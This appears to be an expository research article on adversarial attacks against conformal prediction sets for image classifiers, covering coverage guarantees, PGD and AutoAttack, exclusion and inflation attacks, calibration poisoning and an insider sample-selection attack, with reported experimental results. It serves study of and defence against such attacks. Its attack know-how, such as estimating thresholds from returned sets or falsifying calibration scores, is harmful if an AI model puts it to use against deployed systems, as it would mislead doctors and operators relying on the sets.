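# Adversarial attacks on conformal prediction sets

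## How does a classifier produce a prediction set, and what does the guarantee assume?

Conformal prediction is a statistical method that returns a set of possible answers instead of a single prediction, and the set contains the right answer with a probability that the user picks in advance. Vladimir Vovk and his collaborators developed it in the 1990s. In image classification, where a model assigns a picture to one of a fixed list of classes, the method produces a short list of labels, often one for an easy picture and several for a hard one. Medical diagnosis is a typical use. A doctor can plan better around a list that omits the true condition in at most one case in ten than around a single guess of unknown quality.

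A very small, carefully chosen change to an image's pixels, called an adversarial perturbation, can make an otherwise accurate classifier give a confident wrong answer. The perturbation's effect on a prediction set depends on how the classifier produces the set and what the guarantee assumes about the data.

### From probabilities to a set

The most widely used version is split conformal prediction. It needs a classifier and a batch of labelled examples that played no part in training, the calibration set. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, a textbook, set out the procedure in essentially these steps:

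1. Train the classifier and freeze it. For any input it now outputs one probability per label.
2. Choose a nonconformity score s(x, y), a number that measures how badly label y fits input x. Higher is worse. Compute it for each of the n calibration examples, using the true label.
3. Sort these n scores and take the ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉-th smallest as the threshold. Here α is the error rate that the user accepts, and the brackets mean rounding up.
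4. For a new input, compute the score of every possible label and return all labels whose score is at or below the threshold.

The simplest score, which papers often call THR, is one minus the label's probability. Suppose there are n = 99 calibration examples and α = 0.1, so the target coverage (the share of inputs whose set contains the true label) is 90%. Then (99 + 1) × 0.9 = 90, so the threshold is the 90th smallest of the 99 scores. If that threshold is 0.80, the set contains every label with a score of at most 0.80, which means a probability of at least 0.20.

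Given a picture of a cat, the classifier assigns probabilities of 0.70 to cat, 0.15 to dog, 0.10 to fox and 0.05 to rabbit. The scores, each equal to one minus the probability, are 0.30, 0.85, 0.90 and 0.95. Only cat's score is at or below the threshold of 0.80, so the prediction set is {cat}. If the probabilities had been 0.45, 0.35, 0.15 and 0.05, the set would have contained both cat and dog.

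The n + 1 in step 3 keeps coverage from falling below the target. With 100 calibration examples, an ordinary 90% quantile would be the 90th smallest score, and coverage would be 90/101, or about 89.1%. The formula gives the 91st smallest score instead. With only eight examples, the formula requires the ninth smallest score, which doesn't exist, so the method sets the threshold to infinity and returns every label. This satisfies the coverage guarantee but is useless as a prediction.

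### The rank argument

A threshold from 99 old pictures also works for a new picture of the same kind because the new picture's score is equally likely to take any rank among all 100 scores. That score belongs to the picture's true label, which nobody has revealed. We assume for now that no two scores are equal. The chance that the new score is among the 90 smallest is then 90 in 100.

The method can't compute the new picture's rank among all 100 scores, because the true label is unknown, so it compares each candidate label's score with the 90th smallest of the 99 calibration scores. The true label's score is at or below this threshold exactly when its rank r among all 100 is 90 or less, because r − 1 calibration scores lie below it. Coverage is therefore exactly 90%. In general, coverage is k/(n+1), where k = ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉ and is no larger than n. This value lies between 1 − α and 1 − α +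 1/(n+1). Ties can raise coverage above k/(n+1) but never lower it.

The argument uses exchangeability only to justify the words "equally likely". Formally, the n + 1 examples are exchangeable if their joint distribution stays the same under every reordering. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable, and so are draws without replacement from a finite pool, even though they are not independent. The rest of the argument relies only on sorting and holds for any 100 distinct numbers. An attacker who alters the new picture but not the calibration pictures therefore breaks the argument's only statistical assumption.

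The split version requires that calibration and test examples be exchangeable given the training data, and that nobody tune the score function on the calibration set. This condition is easy to violate by accident. In an exercise from Angelopoulos and colleagues, a user voids the guarantee just by keeping whichever of two finished models has the lower error on the calibration data. The user must also compute the score the same way on calibration and test examples. *Conformal Privacy Auditing* (Huang, Haffari and colleagues, 2026) uses prediction sets to measure how far an attacker can narrow down the person behind an anonymised document, and it requires fresh calibration after any change of prompt, model or web snapshot.

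The guarantee assumes nothing about the quality of the classifier. A poor classifier reaches the same coverage with larger prediction sets. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) describes the extreme case of scores that are pure noise, where the sets are random samples of the labels, just large enough to contain the true label at the required rate.

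Statisticians can also read the procedure as a hypothesis test, and *Conformal Prediction Through the Lens of Hypothesis Testing* (Tibshirani, Barber and Ramdas, 2026) bases its whole account on that reading. The procedure pairs the new picture with a candidate label, adds the pair to the calibration data, and tests whether the enlarged collection is exchangeable. The prediction set contains every label the test does not reject, meaning that the picture with that label looks like an ordinary member of the calibration data. The p-value is (1 + k)/(n + 1), where k is the number of calibration scores at least as large as the candidate's, and the test rejects when the p-value is at most α. For dog, with a score of 0.85, at most nine of the 99 calibration scores are that large, so the p-value is at most 10/100 and dog is excluded.

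### What the 90% averages over

The guarantee is weaker than it sounds, because the 90% is an average over both the calibration examples and the test picture.

A user normally calibrates once, so the coverage they get on future data depends on which calibration examples were drawn. If the draws are independent and there are no ties, this coverage follows a known distribution, which in the example is Beta(90, 10). Its mean is 0.90 and its standard deviation is about 0.03, so a set of 99 examples may well produce 87% or 93% coverage by chance. Angelopoulos and Bates suggest about 1,000 calibration examples, for which coverage typically lies between 88% and 92%. Experiments on attacks have to allow for this spread, because with one calibration set of 99 examples, coverage two points below the target is not evidence of an attack.

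The average over inputs matters more. Angelopoulos and Bates imagine a population in which 90% of people belong to group A and 10% to group B. If the prediction sets always contain the true label for group A and never for group B, coverage is still 90%, as guaranteed. The 90% is the proportion of sets that contain the true label across many pictures, so the set {cat} doesn't mean that this picture has a 90% probability of showing a cat.

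Ideally, coverage would be at least 90% for every input separately, a property called conditional coverage. Without further assumptions about the data, no method can guarantee this in general unless it returns sets too large to be useful. However, a designer can choose a score that spreads the misses more evenly across inputs.

### THR, APS and RAPS

THR gives the smallest sets on average, but it tends to cover hard groups of inputs too rarely and easy ones too often. Romano, Sesia and Candès (2020), in *Classification with Valid and Adaptive Coverage*, trace this unevenness to using the same probability cut-off for every picture, whether one label has nearly all the probability or all labels have about the same. (The textbook version of the THR score is minus the probability, which shifts every score and the threshold by one and leaves the sets unchanged.)

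Their alternative, adaptive prediction sets (APS), ranks the labels from most to least probable and scores each label by adding its probability to those of all the labels ranked above it. For the cat picture, the scores are 0.70, 0.85, 0.95 and 1.00. The threshold of 0.80 does not apply here because it was calculated from THR scores. If calibration with APS gave a threshold of 0.90, the set would be {cat, dog}. To avoid empty sets, some implementations also include the first label whose score exceeds the threshold, which would add fox.

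Romano and colleagues use a randomized version of APS, which counts the probability of all higher-ranked labels plus a random fraction of the label's own. This brings coverage closer to the target, but the same picture can receive different sets on different runs, and occasionally an empty one. They tested APS on simulated data with ten classes, where the true probabilities are known. Even using those true probabilities, a single cut-off on probability fell well short of 90% coverage on the worst-covered slice of inputs. APS reached the target there, with slightly larger sets.

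When there are many classes, APS includes many labels because the long tail of tiny probabilities adds up slowly. Regularized adaptive prediction sets (RAPS) add a penalty, which grows with rank, to the score of every label ranked beyond a chosen position. *Uncertainty Sets for Image Classifiers using Conformal Prediction* (2020) compared the two methods on nine classifiers trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Both came very close to the target coverage, and the RAPS sets were much smaller.

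### Perturbation budgets and the standard attacks

The attacker adds a perturbation δ to the input x, and the size of δ may not exceed a perturbation budget ε. Without this limit, the attacker could replace a picture of a cat with a picture of a dog, and "dog" would be the correct answer. Researchers usually measure the size of δ with the ℓ∞ norm or the ℓ2 norm. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel value. The ℓ2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, so bounding it limits the total change across all pixels.

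Liu, Cui and colleagues (2024), in *The Pitfalls and Promise of Conformal Inference Under Adversarial Attacks*, mostly use an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. With pixel values between 0 and 1, this lets the attacker change every value by up to eight steps on the usual 0 to 255 colour scale. They contrast this with earlier work on conformal prediction, which tested an ℓ2 budget of only 0.125 on CIFAR images (small colour photographs of everyday objects), even though 0.5 was common in research on defences.

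The ℓ2 and ℓ∞ budgets are hard to compare. A CIFAR image has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 values. With an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, an attacker can change every value by about 0.009, which is a little over two colour steps and far less than the ℓ∞ budget allows, or change a single value by half its range, which is more than the ℓ∞ budget allows. A method that withstands one budget may therefore fail under the other, and a coverage figure under attack is hard to interpret without the norm and ε.

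Projected gradient descent (PGD) is a standard attack. It usually starts from a random point within the budget and computes the gradient of the classification loss with respect to the pixels, which gives the direction that increases the loss fastest. It takes a small step in that direction, so despite its name it ascends the loss. If the step leaves the budget, PGD moves the image back to the nearest permitted point. It then repeats the cycle; "PGD100" means 100 repetitions. PGD needs the model's gradients, so in practice the attacker needs access to the model or a good copy of it.

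The strength of PGD depends on its step size and loss function, and a badly tuned attack makes a weak classifier look robust. Croce and Hein published AutoAttack in 2020 to remove the need for tuning. It combines four attacks with fixed settings: two variants of PGD that adjust their own step size, one attack that searches for the smallest change that alters the label, and one that uses random search without gradients. A classifier counts as robust on an image only if all four attacks fail. A successful attack proves that a harmful perturbation exists within the budget, but one may exist even when an attack fails. Both standard PGD and AutoAttack target the classifier's top label, so any effect on the prediction set is incidental.

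The main defence at the level of the classifier is adversarial training, which Madry and colleagues formulated in 2018 as a min-max problem:

min over θ of E[ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ]

Here θ stands for the classifier's parameters, f_θ for its output, L for the loss, and E for the average over training examples (x, y). The inner maximum is the attacker's problem of finding the worst perturbation within the budget, and the outer minimum is the trainer's problem of finding parameters that do well despite it. Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a large network, so in practice the trainer runs a few steps of PGD on each batch and updates the parameters on the perturbed pictures. This multiplies the computation needed for training and gives no guarantee against perturbations that PGD missed. It still helps a good deal, though the protection is far from complete. In the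 2024 experiments of Liu and colleagues, an adversarially trained classifier correctly classified 89.76% of clean CIFAR-10 pictures and 47.75% under AutoAttack at 8/255.

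## What does an attacker gain by changing a prediction set, and what access is needed?

An attack on an ordinary classifier usually aims only to make the top label wrong. A prediction set gives the attacker more options, because people and software may act on its size as well as its contents. For example, a hospital might accept a diagnosis automatically when the set holds a single label and send every other case to a doctor.

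### What the attacker wants

In the cat picture example, the threshold admits every label whose probability is at least 0.20, and the clean picture gives the set {cat}. A perturbation could change the probabilities to 0.15 for cat, 0.45 for dog, 0.30 for fox and 0.10 for rabbit, which would make the set {dog, fox}. This is an exclusion attack because it removes the true label. But the set still has two labels, so under the hospital's rule a person would look at the picture. To avoid that, the attacker needs a small wrong set such as {dog}, which requires pushing the probability of every other label below 0.20.

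An inflation attack enlarges the prediction set by spreading the probability over more labels. With 0.40 for cat, 0.35 for dog, 0.20 for fox and 0.05 for rabbit, the set is {cat, dog, fox}. Cat is still the top label and the set still contains it, so neither accuracy nor coverage falls, and an operator who monitors only those two figures won't notice the attack.

Excluding the true label creates false assurance, because the doctor trusts a short list and nothing on the screen shows that the true condition is missing. Enlarging sets creates extra work. If a hospital processes 1,000 scans a day and 800 get single-label sets, doctors review the other 200. An attacker who adds labels to 200 of the single-label sets doubles the doctors' workload. Software that abstains whenever a set has several labels would stop answering on the attacked inputs. A vehicle that plans for every label in the set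 would brake if an attacker changed {plastic bag} to {plastic bag, pedestrian}, when it would otherwise have driven on.

The harm from either attack also depends on who uses the set. *Conformal Prediction for Long-Tailed Classification* (2025) models two extremes, and real people presumably fall somewhere between them. An expert verifier picks the right label whenever the set contains it, while a random guesser picks any label from the set with equal probability. If the correct label is cat, enlarging {cat} to {cat, dog, fox} doesn't affect the expert's accuracy but cuts the guesser's chance of being right from 1 to 1/3. Replacing {cat} with {dog} makes both of them wrong.

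### How people use prediction sets

*Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (Cresswell, Sui and colleagues, 2024) provides the best controlled evidence that prediction sets help people. In a pre-registered trial, the researchers randomly assigned 450 people to one of three tasks: recognising objects in briefly flashed photographs, naming the emotion in an online comment, or classifying a name in a sentence. Within each task, 50 people got no help, 50 saw the model's top three labels, and 50 saw a conformal set made with RAPS. The two kinds of set had matched coverage. People with conformal sets were more accurate than people with top-three lists on all three tasks, with medium effect sizes (0.4 to 0.7 standard deviations).

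In a follow-up on the emotion task, the researchers tested inflation by deliberately producing larger sets from the same model at the same target coverage. Average size rose from 2.49 to 2.77 labels, and human accuracy fell from 59.1% to 56.9%. The drop is in the expected direction, but it is weak evidence on its own because each accuracy figure has a standard error of more than one point and the comparison was not part of the registered plan. Accuracy at any given set size was about the same in both versions. The larger setting lowered overall accuracy by producing fewer single-label sets, which help people most.

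In *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling*, Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues (2024) found a much bigger gap. Each of 599 valid participants labelled 16 ImageNet pictures with the help of one of four displays: no prediction, the top label, the top ten labels, or a RAPS set. On hard but undistorted pictures, people with RAPS sets were right 74.2% of the time when the sets were smaller (8 labels on average) and 52.8% when they were larger (51.5 on average). However, the researchers sorted pictures by set size and did not vary the size for a given picture, so the pictures with larger sets may just have been harder. On hard pictures that the researchers had also blurred or covered with artificial snow or frost, larger sets did not reduce accuracy.

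Excluding the correct label from a prediction set is a concern because people usually choose from the set. In the trial by Cresswell and colleagues, participants chose a label from the conformal set 95%, 92% and 99% of the time on the three tasks, where the stated coverage was 94%, 92% and 98%. They seem to have trusted the sets about as much as they were told to, which is reasonable unless an attacker has made the stated coverage false. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, 90% of the people given RAPS sets took all their answers for undistorted pictures from the set.

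For one group of ten distorted pictures in that study, the model's top label happened to be wrong every time, so showing it to people was much like showing them a small wrong set. People who saw that label were right 16.9% of the time, compared with 23.6% for people who saw no prediction. The uncertainty ranges overlap slightly, and the distortions made the pictures hard for humans too. An adversarial perturbation normally leaves the picture clear to people, which is why Cresswell and colleagues suggest that a human in the loop may be the most robust defence. I expect that to hold for a picture of a cat, but less so for a scan that a doctor would find ambiguous even without an attack.

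If a system forbids answers outside the prediction set, an error is guaranteed whenever the true label is missing, because a person can't correct it. *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets* (Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez, 2023) compared such a strict system with one that let people answer outside the set, using 194,407 answers from 2,751 participants. The strict system gave higher accuracy without an attacker, but it is more exposed to an attacker who removes the true label.

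None of these studies included an attack. There is also no agreed standard for what a person should do with a prediction set, and *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) argues that its optimal use is underdefined. Claims about how an attack would harm people who use these sets are therefore extrapolations, and they are better supported for exclusion than for inflation.

### Earlier attacks on uncertainty estimates

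Attacks that target a model's uncertainty but leave its answers unchanged predate the attacks on conformal prediction. Galil and El-Yaniv (2021), in *Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy*, studied classifiers that answer only when their confidence is above a threshold. Their attack, ACE, lowers the confidence of correct predictions and raises the confidence of incorrect ones. If a step would change the predicted label, ACE halves the step and tries again, up to 15 times. If every attempt would still change the label, ACE leaves the image unmodified, so accuracy stays exactly the same.

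Damage here is the average error rate among accepted pictures over all possible cut-offs. For a ResNet50 network on ImageNet, it rose from 7.0% to 45.7%, while accuracy stayed at 76.01%. An uninformative confidence score would give about 24%, the network's overall error rate, so the attacked scores were much worse than uninformative ones. The attacker had no access to the network's internals and computed the perturbations on ten substitute networks. Those were also ResNet50s, which probably helped. Against a different architecture, EfficientNetB0, the same substitutes raised the average error rate from 6.9% to 30.1%.

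The perturbations were small, averaging about five colour steps in the ResNet50 test. Under a tighter budget they averaged less than one step, and the error figure still reached 43.7%. A practical weakness of ACE is that the attacker must know which predictions are correct. Galil and El-Yaniv suggest using another accurate model as a guide, or ignoring whether predictions are correct. An attacker trying to bankrupt a lender, for example, could raise the model's confidence in every approval and lower it in every refusal.

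If ACE were applied to prediction sets, it would tend to enlarge the sets of correctly classified pictures and shrink those of misclassified ones. The attacker would get both inflated sets and small wrong ones, though Galil and El-Yaniv did not test this.

In *Adversarial Attacks Against Uncertainty Quantification*, Ledda, Angioni and colleagues (2023) describe two kinds of attack, neither of which needs true labels. An overconfidence attack lowers the reported uncertainty whether or not the prediction is right, which they class as a threat to the system's integrity. An underconfidence attack raises the uncertainty and threatens availability, for instance by giving doctors unnecessary cases to check. For prediction sets, the first corresponds roughly to small sets that omit the true label, and the second to inflated sets.

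The experiments covered only the overconfidence attack. The targets included ensembles, which measure uncertainty by the disagreement between several networks, and dropout, which measures it by the disagreement between runs of one network with random parts switched off. The most effective version pushed all the outputs towards the label that the model already favoured. One test mixed 600 CIFAR-10 pictures with 900 pictures from classes the model had never seen. Without an attack, the model was most uncertain about the unfamiliar pictures and rejected those first. As the perturbations of the unfamiliar pictures grew, the model began to reject the familiar ones first.

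In *On the Robustness of Adversarial Training Against Uncertainty Attacks*, Ledda, Scodeller and colleagues (2024) describe attacks by Obadinma and colleagues that push confidence up, down, or to random levels that look more natural. They also argue, from theory and from tests on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet models, that adversarial training protects uncertainty estimates without a special defence. Galil and El-Yaniv, however, had found that standard adversarial training gave little protection against ACE.

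The two findings may be compatible. Ledda and colleagues measure how far an attacker can move the uncertainty of a single picture, and adversarial training narrows that range. ACE only has to change how the pictures rank by confidence, and small movements can do that if the model's confidence values are close together. A prediction set, by contrast, changes only if a label's score crosses the threshold.

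### Points of entry and useful knowledge

An attacker can change the test image or tamper with the data and scores used to set the threshold. *Robust Yet Efficient Conformal Prediction Sets* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2024) defines evasion as perturbing a test input so that the prediction set excludes its true label, while the calibration data stay clean. In the paper's version of poisoning, the attacker alters the features or labels of up to k calibration examples to reduce coverage. The table adds other routes and the goal of making prediction sets larger.

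| Point of entry | What the attacker changes | Effect on prediction sets | Useful knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test input | One picture, within a perturbation budget | Exclusion, inflation or a small wrong set for that picture | Model weights or a substitute model; the true label for exclusion; the threshold |
| Training data | Examples or labels used to train the classifier | Usually larger sets; average coverage holds if calibration is clean | The training method |
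| Calibration data | Inputs or labels that fix the threshold | A lower threshold excludes more true labels; a higher one inflates sets | The model's scores and α |
| Reported scores | Numbers that a participant sends to a shared calibration | The same as for calibration data | α and the other participants' scores |
| Choice of calibration sample | Nothing in the data, only which sample to use | Lower coverage or larger sets, within the range of chance | The threshold from each sample |

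The coverage guarantee doesn't depend on having a good classifier, which is why the training-data row may look harmless. Average coverage can still hide a targeted attack, such as one that makes the classifier fail on a single rare disease. The guarantee no longer holds if the attacker trains the classifier to respond to a hidden mark and later adds that mark to test pictures, because the calibration pictures don't have it.

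An attacker who changes calibration data or scores can move the threshold for every future input. To exclude more labels from prediction sets, the attacker can make the calibration examples look easier than they are, for example by replacing the true label of a misclassified picture with the model's wrong answer. This lowers the picture's score and may lower the threshold.

For attacks on a test input, the true label is often the easiest information to get, since people generally know what is in the picture they submit, and an attacker who only wants to inflate the set doesn't need it. The threshold depends on the calibration scores as well as α, so knowing α alone doesn't reveal it, but an attacker can estimate it from the returned sets. If the attacker's copy of the model gives 0.35 to the last label in the set and 0.15 to the first label left out, the cut-off is somewhere between those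 values, and more queries narrow the range. An attacker who can't estimate the threshold can still shift the scores as far as the perturbation budget allows, and OPSA, an inflation attack, works without the threshold.

### How realistic is each kind of access?

Test inputs are the most exposed to attack, because many systems accept pictures from strangers. ACE succeeded using substitute networks, which suggests that hiding a model's weights does little to protect it. The attacker does need control over the digital file. Someone who can only place an object in front of a camera has a harder job, because lighting, angle and compression interfere with a finely tuned perturbation.

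Outsiders can reach training data when developers collect it from the web. Calibration sets are smaller and easier to check by hand, so I think an outsider is much less likely to reach them, unless the operator keeps recalibrating on user feedback. When several hospitals pool their scores, a dishonest hospital needs no technical skill to send false ones, and the coordinator may have no right to inspect the patient data behind them.

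The person who runs the calibration needs even less. *Replicable Conformal Prediction* (2026) includes a "selection attack" in which an insider draws 20 calibration samples of 5,000 examples each and uses the one with the lowest coverage. Every example is genuine, and in practice the insider only has to pick the sample that gives the lowest threshold. Chance variation in coverage limits the damage. For a 90% target, the worst of 20 independent samples of that size would fall short by about 0.8 percentage points on average. With samples of 99 examples, the shortfall would be about six points.

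Galil and El-Yaniv and both groups led by Ledda worked with research models and public image collections. Their experiments show what is technically possible but don't document an attack on a deployed conformal system. Such an attack could have gone unnoticed, because an inflated set looks just like the set a model produces for a difficult image, and an operator who keeps no record of set sizes would have little chance of telling the two apart.

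## When does an attack remove the true label, and when does it enlarge the set?

Suppose an attacker perturbs the cat picture so that the classifier gives 0.15 to cat, 0.60 to dog, 0.15 to fox and 0.10 to rabbit. The classifier is now wrong, but the effect on the prediction set depends largely on which pictures the operator used to set the threshold. Researchers either compute the threshold from unperturbed pictures and attack only the test pictures (clean calibration), or run the same attack on both the calibration and test pictures (attacked calibration).

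The clean threshold of 0.80 admits labels with a probability of at least 0.20, so the set is {dog}. The hospital that accepts single-label sets automatically would accept this wrong answer.

Suppose the operator had calibrated on attacked pictures instead. The model gives the true labels of those pictures lower probabilities, so the 90th smallest of the 99 scores is higher, say 0.97. A label then needs a probability of only 0.03 to enter the set, and the attacked picture's set contains all four labels. The clean picture's set also contains all four, because their probabilities are 0.70, 0.15, 0.10 and 0.05.

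| | Clean test picture | Attacked test picture |
|---|---|---|
| Clean calibration (threshold 0.80) | {cat}; coverage about 90% | {dog}; coverage falls |
| Attacked calibration (threshold 0.97) | All four labels; coverage above 90% | All four labels; coverage about 90% |

The attacker did exactly the same thing to the picture in both rows. (An attacker who wants large sets can also get them under clean calibration, but the attacks in this section all try to lower the true label's probability.)

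### Coverage when the threshold stays put

Call the threshold q. Under clean calibration q doesn't move, so the true label stays in the set only if its score on the perturbed picture is still at or below q. An ideal attacker picks the perturbation that raises this score the most. Coverage against that attacker is

P( max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of s(x + δ, y) ≤ q )

where x is a test picture, y is its true label and ε is the perturbation budget. With ε = 0 this is ordinary coverage. As ε grows, the worst score can only rise, so coverage can only fall.

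How much an attack must raise the true label's score to exclude it depends on the picture's clean score. The cat picture's clean score is 0.30, which is 0.50 below the threshold, so the attack had to add more than 0.50, and it added 0.55. A harder picture with a clean score of 0.70 is only 0.10 below the threshold, so a much weaker attack would exclude its true label.

A perturbation's effect depends on its direction as well as its size. *Ensuring Calibration Robustness in Split Conformal Prediction Under Adversarial Attacks* (2025) separates random perturbations from adversarial ones, which move the input in the worst direction. Both break exchangeability, but a random perturbation usually raises the true label's score far less than an adversarial one of the same size.

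Real attacks only approximate the maximum in the formula. *Efficient Robust Conformal Prediction via Lipschitz-Bounded Networks* (Massena, Andéol and colleagues, 2025) defines coverage under any particular attack and shows that the worst-case expression is a lower bound on it. PGD may miss the worst perturbation, so coverage measured under PGD is an optimistic estimate of coverage under the strongest attack.

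### Losing first place is not enough

To fool an ordinary classifier, the attacker only has to push the true label out of first place. Suppose the true label is cat, the prediction set includes every label with a probability of at least 0.20, and the attacked model assigns 0.40 to cat, 0.45 to dog, 0.10 to fox and 0.05 to rabbit. The classifier is wrong, but the prediction set {cat, dog} still contains the true label. To exclude cat, the attacker has to push its probability below 0.20, so exclusion is usually harder than misclassification.

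PGD is well suited to removing the true label when the sets use the THR score. Its usual loss is the negative logarithm of the true label's probability, so any step that raises the loss also raises that label's THR score, and PGD keeps trying to increase the loss after a wrong label has become the top one. An attack that searches for the smallest change that alters the top label, like one of the four in AutoAttack, would tend to leave the true label a close second and still inside the set.

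The choice of score can also change the outcome. APS adds up the probabilities from the top, so in the attacked picture at the start of this section, dog scores 0.60. Cat and fox tie, so one scores 0.75 and the other 0.90. With the APS threshold of 0.90 from the earlier example, the set is {dog, cat, fox}. The clean picture's set was {cat, dog}, so the same perturbation removes cat under THR but only adds fox under APS, even though both thresholds come from clean pictures. To exclude cat from the APS set, the attacker would have to shift nearly all the probability to the labels ranked above it. For instance, if dog had 0.92 and cat had 0.05, cat would score 0.97.

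### Measured losses on images

The most widely cited measurements come from *Adversarially Robust Conformal Prediction* (2022), in which Gendler, Weng and colleagues proposed the first conformal method designed for adversarial inputs and tested the ordinary method for comparison. Training and calibration used clean pictures, and they attacked every test picture with PGD under an ℓ2 budget. The target coverage was 90% (α = 0.1) and the score was THR. They repeated the random split into calibration and test pictures 50 times, with 5,000 calibration pictures for each CIFAR dataset and 25,000 for ImageNet, so chance variation in coverage is well under one percentage point.

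| Data and network | ℓ2 budget | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Coverage under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-110 | 0.125 | 89.94% | 26.70% | 27.27% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-110 | 0.125 | 71.03% | 12.19% | 29.24% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 0.25 | 75.69% | 19.59% | 38.02% |
| CIFAR-10, VGG-19 | 0.125 | 93.10% | 54.96% | About 30% |

The perturbations that cause these large losses are tiny. An ℓ2 budget of 0.125, spread evenly over a CIFAR image, changes each pixel value by about 0.6 of a colour step. On ImageNet, where images have far more pixels, a budget of 0.25 changes each value by about a sixth of a step.

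The last two columns show how much harder it was to exclude the true label than to cause a misclassification. On CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, coverage under attack was 17 or 18 points higher than accuracy. Clean accuracy on these datasets was in the 70s, so the sets had to include lower-ranked labels to reach 90% coverage, and a true label that had lost first place often stayed in. On CIFAR-10, the ResNet's clean accuracy was close to the 90% target, so a set with only the top label already covered about 90% of pictures, and exclusion was hardly any harder than misclassification.

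With the VGG network, excluding the true label was easier than causing a misclassification, the reverse of the usual order. The network's clean accuracy was above the 90% coverage target, so the threshold had to exclude some correct top labels to bring coverage down to the target. Under THR, a set that omits the top label is empty, because every other label has a worse score. In the attacked test, accuracy was about 55% and coverage about 30%, so for at least a quarter of the pictures the classifier was right and the set was empty. An implementation that always returns the top label would have kept coverage at 55% or more. Whether exclusion is harder than misclassification therefore depends on the threshold, and an accurate classifier with a modest coverage target can make exclusion easier.

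An empty set is a sign to the operator that something is wrong, but an attack may not show up in the average set size. When Gendler and colleagues reran the ResNet experiments without an attack, ordinary conformal prediction gave sets of about the same average size as under attack. An exclusion attack can thus cut coverage by more than half while the average set size looks normal.

Smaller budgets reduce coverage much less. In *Verifiably Robust Conformal Prediction*, Jeary, Hosseini and colleagues (2024) also calibrated on clean pictures with a 90% target and ran PGD for 100 steps. Their ℓ2 budgets were 0.03 on CIFAR-10 and 0.02 on CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet (a reduced version of ImageNet with 200 classes), and coverage fell only to 87.8%, 89.0% and 88.6%. Under an ℓ∞ budget of 0.001, about a quarter of a colour step, coverage on CIFAR-10 was 87.2%.

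On CIFAR-10, the loss was two points at one budget and 63 points at a budget about four times as large. The networks also differed, which may explain part of the gap. Jeary and colleagues used small convolutional networks whose sets were large before any attack, averaging 6.7 labels on CIFAR-100 and 38.2 on TinyImageNet. When sets are large, a label needs little probability to be included, so the attacker has to lower the true label's probability further to exclude it.

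*One Sample is Enough to Make Conformal Prediction Robust* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2025) reports the same pattern. After calibration on clean images, coverage "drastically decreases" when the test images are attacked with PGD, even if the perturbation is imperceptible. The paper plots coverage against the attack budget but gives no numerical values, so its results can't be added to the table above.

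Massena and colleagues tried to calculate how low coverage could go under any attack. This requires a limit on how far a perturbation can move a score. Suppose the network's design guarantees that a score changes by at most 2 for each unit of ℓ2 distance. An attack with an ℓ2 budget of 0.1 can then raise a score by at most 0.2. If the threshold is 0.80, every picture whose true label scored 0.60 or less before the attack keeps that label in its set. Coverage under attack therefore can't fall below the share of such pictures.

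Gendler and colleagues had already proposed a floor of this kind, computed from the calibration scores. Massena and colleagues found an error in the proof, which applies the conformal guarantee to a coverage level that depends on those scores, although the guarantee holds only for a level chosen in advance. They found the same error in a 2024 proposition by Zargarbashi and colleagues. Massena and colleagues correct it by counting the pictures in a separate batch of examples and subtracting a margin for sampling error. The resulting floor holds for every budget at once, with a probability the auditor chooses. With thousands of calibration pictures, the original error probably makes little difference in practice.

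The method needs a network whose sensitivity has a known and fairly tight limit, which rules out most networks in ordinary use. On CIFAR-10, Massena and colleagues calibrated on 3,000 images and audited on 5,000. The floor was higher for networks built so that their outputs change slowly as the input changes than for a conventional network analysed with verification software. The difference comes partly from the networks and partly from the looseness of the software's bounds.

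### Attacking a smoothed score

Some defences replace the score with its average over many noisy copies of the image, which limits how fast the score can change as the image changes. Ordinary PGD is a poor test of such a score because it follows the gradient at a single image, and the direction that changes the score most there may have little effect on the average.

Gendler and colleagues therefore used SmoothAdv, a variant of PGD that Salman and colleagues published in 2019. At each step, the attacker adds random noise to several copies of the current picture, runs the network on all of them and averages the outputs. The attacker then computes the loss on that average and follows its gradient. The rest is ordinary PGD. Using more copies takes more computation, because every step needs a gradient for each one.

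With smoothed scores and a threshold still set on clean data, coverage under SmoothAdv was 86.78% on CIFAR-10, 87.10% on CIFAR-100 and 88.12% on ImageNet, compared with 27%, 29% and 38% for the plain scores under PGD. Smoothing accounts for only part of the difference, because the researchers had also trained these networks on noisy images, which made them more robust but less accurate. On CIFAR-10, clean accuracy was 75.19% instead of 89.94%, and the sets were larger.

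The attack may also have been too weak. Measured coverage was higher than the theoretical floor, and Gendler and colleagues suggest that an attack better fitted to the smoothed score might close part of the gap. The proof of that floor is flawed, so the size of the gap is uncertain. In their CIFAR-10 results, coverage with the THR score varied greatly between classes and tended to be too low for four of them (bird, cat, deer and dog, if the classes are in the dataset's usual order). Coverage with APS was much more even.

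The noise has to be unpredictable too. The method of Zargarbashi and colleagues adds noise to each picture only once, and its guarantee holds on average over possible noise draws. They point out that an attacker who faces a fixed draw can break coverage. Reusing the same random seed for every picture might give an attacker that opportunity.

### Why attacked calibration restores coverage

In attacked calibration, the researcher applies the same attack procedure to every calibration example and to the test example. If the examples were exchangeable before the attack, they remain exchangeable after it, so the rank argument applies to the attacked scores as it did to the clean ones.

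The procedure may use the model's gradients, the true label and fresh random starting points, provided it treats every example alike. An attack that targets the final threshold doesn't meet this condition, because the threshold is computed from the calibration examples and so can't be used to create them.

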